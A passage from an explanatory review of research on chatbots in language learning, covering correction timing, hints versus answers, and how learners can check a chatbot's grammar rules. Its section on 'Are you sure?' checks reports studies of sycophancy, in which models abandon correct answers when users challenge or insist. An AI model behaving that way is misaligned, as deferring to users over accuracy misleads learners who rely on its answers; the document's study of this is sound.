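The timing trial began with 66 university students, almost all native Czech speakers, who chatted with a bot based on GPT-3. They completed 12 sessions in four weeks. One group saw a correction as soon as they made a mistake, and the other received a list of corrections at the end of each conversation. The system corrected only the first mistake in each message, sometimes by giving the right version and sometimes by marking the word that was wrong.

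Afterwards, each of the 54 students who finished received 25 sentences from their own conversations, about 15 of them faulty, and tried to correct the mistakes. The groups did not differ significantly, but with so few students, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect of timing. The estimated difference was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

This was a sensible test of whether students could fix their own mistakes, but it didn't show what they had learned from the corrections. They took no grammar test at the start, and some of the errors may have been slips they would have caught on a second reading. The number of mistakes in their conversations also didn't change significantly over the 12 sessions. Nonetheless, 39 of the 54 students believed they had learned some English.

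Students who received immediate corrections came to see chatbots as more effective for learning, while the other group's opinion hardly changed. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Qun in which immediate and delayed feedback worked about equally well, and both worked better than none. A learner can therefore choose whichever timing makes them more likely to read the corrections.

#### Grammar gains without a comparison

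Zhou and Du Preez aimed to teach grammar rather than just correct it. Twenty first-year students at a Chinese university attended four sessions of up to two hours over six weeks in 2024, using ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The lessons combined the chatbot with established learning strategies, such as working out rules, planning and checking one's own progress. The students wrote a 350-word argumentative essay before the first session and another after the last, and their grammar scores improved significantly.

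The gain is encouraging, but the chatbot may not have caused it. The students had volunteered and were also taking a year-long course in academic English. Six weeks of lessons and practice might have improved their grammar anyway. The two researchers also marked the essays themselves. Even if the gain came from the sessions, it could be due to the strategies, which a teacher could have taught without ERNIE Bot.

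#### Better models, better essays

Susanto and colleagues collected texts from 90 secondary-school students in Hong Kong. In 2022, the first 44 used early models such as GPT-2, which could supply little more than a few sentences at a time. The other 46 used much stronger chatbots, including GPT-4, which could write a whole article. Two raters marked each text for content, language and organisation, with a maximum total of 15.

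The best 30 or so students in each group earned similar marks. Below that rank, students with newer models did much better, often earning nearly twice the marks. The largest gains were in content, followed by organisation and language. A stronger model can evidently make a weak writer's text look like a better writer's, though Susanto and colleagues found that it rarely closed the whole gap.

The students had also marked which passages came from a chatbot. Texts with a larger share of chatbot writing tended to have longer words and sentences but lower marks from the raters. Weaker writers may have relied on the chatbot more, so this doesn't show that the chatbot lowered the marks.

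The comparison between the models has problems too. The first group wrote stories and the second wrote feature articles, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The paper also dates the second group's work to between December 2022 and June 2023, but its list of available models includes Claude 3, which Anthropic did not release until 2024. Susanto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure learning. The study is good evidence that an assisted essay has become a less reliable guide to a student's ability, but not that the students learned less.

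### Which kinds of help favour learning?

The best-supported advice is to try before seeing the answer. In the Turkish experiment, students did better in the exam after practising with hints than with a chatbot that would give the answer. Similarly, pupils in the reading experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues remembered more after taking their own notes than after using a chatbot. Both experiments assigned students to conditions at random, but neither tested L2 grammar. The evidence from language learning is weaker. Thai students who wrote first and then compared their text with ChatGPT's improved sharply, but they were a single class.

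A hint helps only if the learner knows enough to act on it, as the Korean pupils showed. Someone who has never learned the form *met*, for example, can't recall it. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to give one hint, wait for an attempt, and then show the answer with a short explanation. No experiment described here tested that sequence, but Myung and colleagues also recommend adapting the help to the learner's level and the time available.

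After an ordinary correction, a learner can also add the missing steps by closing the chat, rewriting the sentence from memory, and using the same form in two or three new sentences the next day. After correcting "Yesterday I have met my teacher", for example, they might write about a film they saw last week. Unlike copying the corrected sentence, these steps require recall and show whether the learner can apply the rule elsewhere.

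It is much less certain that finished corrections harm language learning. The studies of word retention have conflicting results, and none of the four classroom studies included a group that learned without a chatbot. Even a finished correction may help a learner who would otherwise receive none. A trial that randomly assigned L2 learners to finished corrections, hints or no chatbot, and tested them on new sentences a month later, would provide much firmer evidence.

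## Can learners catch a chatbot's mistakes?

A learner who asks a chatbot whether *discuss* takes *about* doesn't know the answer, so they are badly placed to judge the reply. A teacher of German would notice at once that GPT-4's rule about verb position was false, but a learner who needed the rule has little to compare it with, and nothing in the chatbot's fluent wording shows that it is wrong.

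### How often people accept a wrong answer

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested this by asking 90 Americans which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. They randomly assigned each person to a search engine or a tool that ran on GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, 92% of decisions were right with the search engine and 95% with the GPT tool, which also cut the time from 3.4 minutes to 1.6.

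The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the model often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of the search users chose correctly, but only 47% of the GPT users did.

The GPT users were less alert than the 47% figure suggests. The tool's answer varied with the wording of the question. It gave 24 of the 51 users correct information and the other 27 the wrong figure, and all 27 chose the wrong car. Nobody asked again about the strangely small number, and GPT users rated their tool as reliable as search users rated theirs.

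In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, the tool warned users by highlighting in red any number to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. The warning raised accuracy on the difficult pair from 26% to 53%, and to 58% when the tool also marked the more probable numbers in green. Ordinary chatbots don't give such warnings about doubtful grammar rules. A second look was also unusually useful in this experiment, because the researchers had made sure that asking again would bring up the right figures.

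Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make people better at noticing the rest. A learner may also have fewer clues than these shoppers, who could have questioned why a large car had so little room.

### Does knowing more of the language help?

Stronger learners should catch more of a chatbot's mistakes, because they know more correct sentences that a false rule would forbid. In *Navigating AI feedback in translation training*, Chen and Lou (2026) had 78 translation students in China accept or reject each of ChatGPT-3.5's suggestions and write down why. The students accepted 68.2% on average. Stronger students accepted a smaller share than weaker ones at the same stage of study, and postgraduates accepted a smaller share than undergraduates. But Chen and Lou did not count how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so students who accepted fewer may have been rejecting good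 advice rather than catching mistakes.

Sakai et al. found that learners accepted ChatGPT-4's corrections without question when they understood them. Native-speaking lecturers often preferred simpler versions and found some of the complex corrections unnatural. The corrections that learners struggled to understand often concerned their own original errors, so learners may have been least able to judge the corrections they most needed. Learners with better English made better use of the corrections.

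Ranalli (2021), in *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing*, found that trust in Grammarly, rather than proficiency, determined how students handled its suggestions. Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *Unpacking the Rejection of L2 Students Toward ChatGPT-Generated Feedback*, report that 45 university students rejected 45.9% of ChatGPT's feedback on their writing, and 58.7% of its comments on content. They were more willing to accept its advice on language, which is harder for a learner to dispute.

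To measure how well learners at different levels catch mistakes, researchers would have to mix false rules with true ones and count how many of each the learners accept.

### Do the usual checks work?

#### Asking the chatbot if it is sure

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is the simplest check, but the question itself can change the answer. Models tend to defer to users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and challenged every answer in two ways.

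| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 lost, 7 repaired | 14 lost, 11 repaired |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 lost, 10 repaired | 93 lost, 11 repaired |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 lost, 6 repaired | 30 lost, 11 repaired |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 lost, 12 repaired | 14 lost, 18 repaired |

GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its right answers after a mild question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 71% of its right answers after a flat contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its right answers in both cases. The questions were not about language, and newer models may behave differently, but a learner can't easily find out how a particular model reacts to being challenged.

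Whether a challenge helps on average depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

Challenging a chatbot's answers increases the share that are right only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* is the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects, and *k* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, *c* was 50% and *k* was 4% on school science questions, so a challenge would help only if fewer than about 93% of its first answers were right.

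If those rates also held for grammar, asking "Are you sure?" after every answer would lower the best models' accuracy on ordinary sentences by about two points, from about 97%. On the hardest sentences in the tests by Burkert and colleagues, it would raise the best model's accuracy by about 13 points, from about 68%. The question would therefore be more useful for difficult points than for routine ones.

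The model also corrects more of its mistakes when its reply has space for reasoning. On general knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when Lee limited its reply to 96 tokens, and 43% when the limit was 1,024. A learner who adds "just answer yes or no" may be removing the reasoning that makes the check useful.

The reply can show whether the model has reconsidered or just given in to the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models on arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and 85–94% of its replies with new working ended with the right answer under most of the polite challenges. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any working, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones. In grammar, the equivalent of new working is a reason that fits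 the original sentence and some new examples. An apology is a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. OLMo-2, another small model in Lee's study, opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but dropped only about 20% of its right answers.

The learner's wording also affects the chatbot's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that naming an answer in the challenge ("I think the answer is X") made small models adopt it 14 to 50 percentage points more often. Appeals to authority are risky too. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested two leading models as tutors in science, maths and economics, and some replies gave way when students insisted that their notes were right. It is safer to ask "Which of these is standard English, or are both?" than "My teacher says it's *discuss about*, right?"

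Learners may not notice even when a chatbot disagrees with them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined models' replies to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that agreeable or indirect phrasing often obscured the correction.

#### Asking again, or asking another model

A new chat removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the model may repeat its mistake. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, retested a small model on 81 factual questions that it had answered wrongly twice. Asking it several more times corrected two of the errors, and starting a new chat corrected none.

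That seems to contradict Lee's results, but Lee's questions had four options, so a model that switched from a wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of picking the right one by luck. Many of Lee's questions could also be solved by reasoning, whereas Tran asked for short facts. Asking which preposition follows a rare verb is more like asking one of Tran's questions, so identical answers in separate chats are weak evidence that the chatbot is right.

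A second model catches mistakes that only the first makes. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, flagged most of the unsuitable scientific terms that GPT-4o had missed. But models can also share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text. Several accepted the same wrong Finnish form for "to Thailand". So if two models each give a false rule 5% of the time, both may do so more often than the 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) we would expect if their mistakes were independent.

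The learner should give the second model the original question without the first model's answer. Otherwise the reply will partly depend on how easily the second model is swayed. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven leading models with their own and one another's arguments, and found that whether a model changed its answer depended more on which model was challenged than on which had written the argument. If the two models disagree, that is a reason to check a grammar book rather than ask a third model and accept the majority answer.

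#### Asking for sources and opening them

Learners who open the sources a chatbot cites can catch invented references and quotations, and can judge the publisher. They have to read the page, though, and few participants in Melumad and Yun's experiment clicked on any link. Even a real page on the right topic may not support the rule the chatbot gave.

In Tran's experiment, a model given one sentence from a search of reference texts corrected 67–76% of its persistent errors if the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% if it didn't. Across four models, sentences without the answer also made up to 70% of previously correct answers wrong. A learner should therefore look for the exact sentence that states the rule, and can then paste it into the chat and ask how it applies to their own sentence.

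#### Checking a dictionary or grammar book

Learners can check in a good learner's dictionary whether *discuss* takes *about*, and can use a full grammar to find out whether a rule is too broad. But neither book shows whether the rule applies to their own sentence. A dictionary may even seem to confirm a false explanation, such as GPT-4's claim that *Menschen* was plural in *jedem Menschen*, because *Menschen* is also the plural form.

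This check also depends on finding the right entry, and there may not be one for a subtle point of register or a whole sentence that sounds odd.

#### Searching for the phrase

Searching for an exact phrase in quotation marks can show that wording the chatbot replaced was fine, as long as the examples come from good writers. This doesn't test the chatbot's reason for a correction, though. A search for "mit 2 Zimmern" would support GPT-4's correction but wouldn't reveal that its explanation about numbers was false.

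### Teaching learners to use chatbots and corpora together

Liu and Zou (2025), in *Enhancing students' L2 writing by integrating artificial intelligence with corpus-based language pedagogy*, trained 50 English majors at a university in China to use AI tools and corpora. The students then revised their drafts with the tools they preferred and noted which one they used for each change. They used corpora mainly to refine collocations and AI more often to revise whole sentences.

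That division makes sense because a corpus gives direct evidence of which words go together but can't rewrite a clumsy sentence. But all the students had both tools, so the study can't show whether using both works better than using either one alone.

Learners also need to interpret the evidence correctly. *Integrating critical corpus and AI literacies in applied linguistics* (Pérez-Paredes, Curry and Aguado Jiménez, 2025) describes two 50-minute training sessions, one on corpora and one on AI, for English students at a university in southern Europe. In the workshops that followed, 37 students used Sketch Engine, a corpus program, to find which words typically occur together. They scored more than 5 out of 6 on average with *shrewd* and *haughty*.

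Many students made mistakes with the verb *scowl*. Some reported that it goes with "Zelda" and "Fayette", the names of characters in a piece of fan fiction in the corpus. None of them mentioned the useful pattern, which is that *scowl* tends to appear in stories. These students were at upper-intermediate to advanced level, so beginners would probably need more help.

In a separate task, the students asked ChatGPT whether verbs in newspaper extracts should be active or passive, and rated how sure they were of its answers. About a third of the 185 responses expressed some certainty, many others were conditional or expressed doubts, and only one was a plain "not sure". When later asked to reflect on ChatGPT's limitations, students recommended checking it against reliable sources, but about 11% of them used ChatGPT to help write their reflections.

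Pérez-Paredes and colleagues argue that learning to question corpus data could help students question a chatbot. Their workshops didn't test this, because students used the corpus for vocabulary and ChatGPT for grammar. A more direct lesson would have students check ChatGPT's claims in the corpus, then give them new claims, some of them false, to judge alone.

### Checking one rule from start to finish

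Suppose a learner writes "If it will make you feel better, I'll come with you," and a chatbot changes *will make* to *makes* and says that English never uses *will* after *if*. The learner has heard a similar rule in class but remembers seeing *if* and *will* together.

1. **Find the part that could be false.** The doubtful word is *never*. A single good counterexample would disprove the rule as stated.
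2. **Ask a neutral question in a new chat.** "Can *will* follow *if* in standard English? If so, when?" The reply may mention "I don't know if she will come", where *if* means *whether*. That disproves *never*, but it doesn't settle the learner's sentence, which is a real condition.
3. **Look up the point in a full grammar.** Under *if* or *conditionals*, the learner should find that English normally uses the present tense for a future condition, as in "If it rains tomorrow, we'll stay at home." A detailed grammar will also give exceptions. One is a condition that concerns the result of the main action: here, the person will feel better because the learner comes along.
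4. **Search for the phrase.** A quoted search for "if it will make you feel better" should turn up examples in novels and other edited writing. The learner reads a few to check that they have the same meaning.

The chatbot's rule works for most future conditions but is false as stated. The original sentence was correct, and so is the version with *makes*. A learner who stopped after the first page of a beginner's grammar might have wrongly accepted the rule, because such a page may give the same simplified version.

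This check might take six minutes. It is worth doing if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *t*

where *p* is the chance that the rule is wrong, *q* the chance that the check will reveal it, *t* the time it takes, and *L* the time the learner would give up to avoid the mistake. Suppose *q* is 80%. If only 3% of rules of this kind are wrong, *L* has to be more than 250 minutes, and few grammar mistakes are that costly. If 30% are wrong, 25 minutes is enough. These are rough guesses, but they explain why checking everything is a poor use of time. In the Dhaka study, students who used both tools scored highest but also took longest.

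An essay with 15 corrections would take an hour and a half to check this way. The learner could instead accept added articles and the *-s* in *she works* without checking, and run a one-minute search on any phrase they were sorry to lose. They could save the full check for a rule that contains *always* or *never*, contradicts something they have read, or will affect many sentences they write later.
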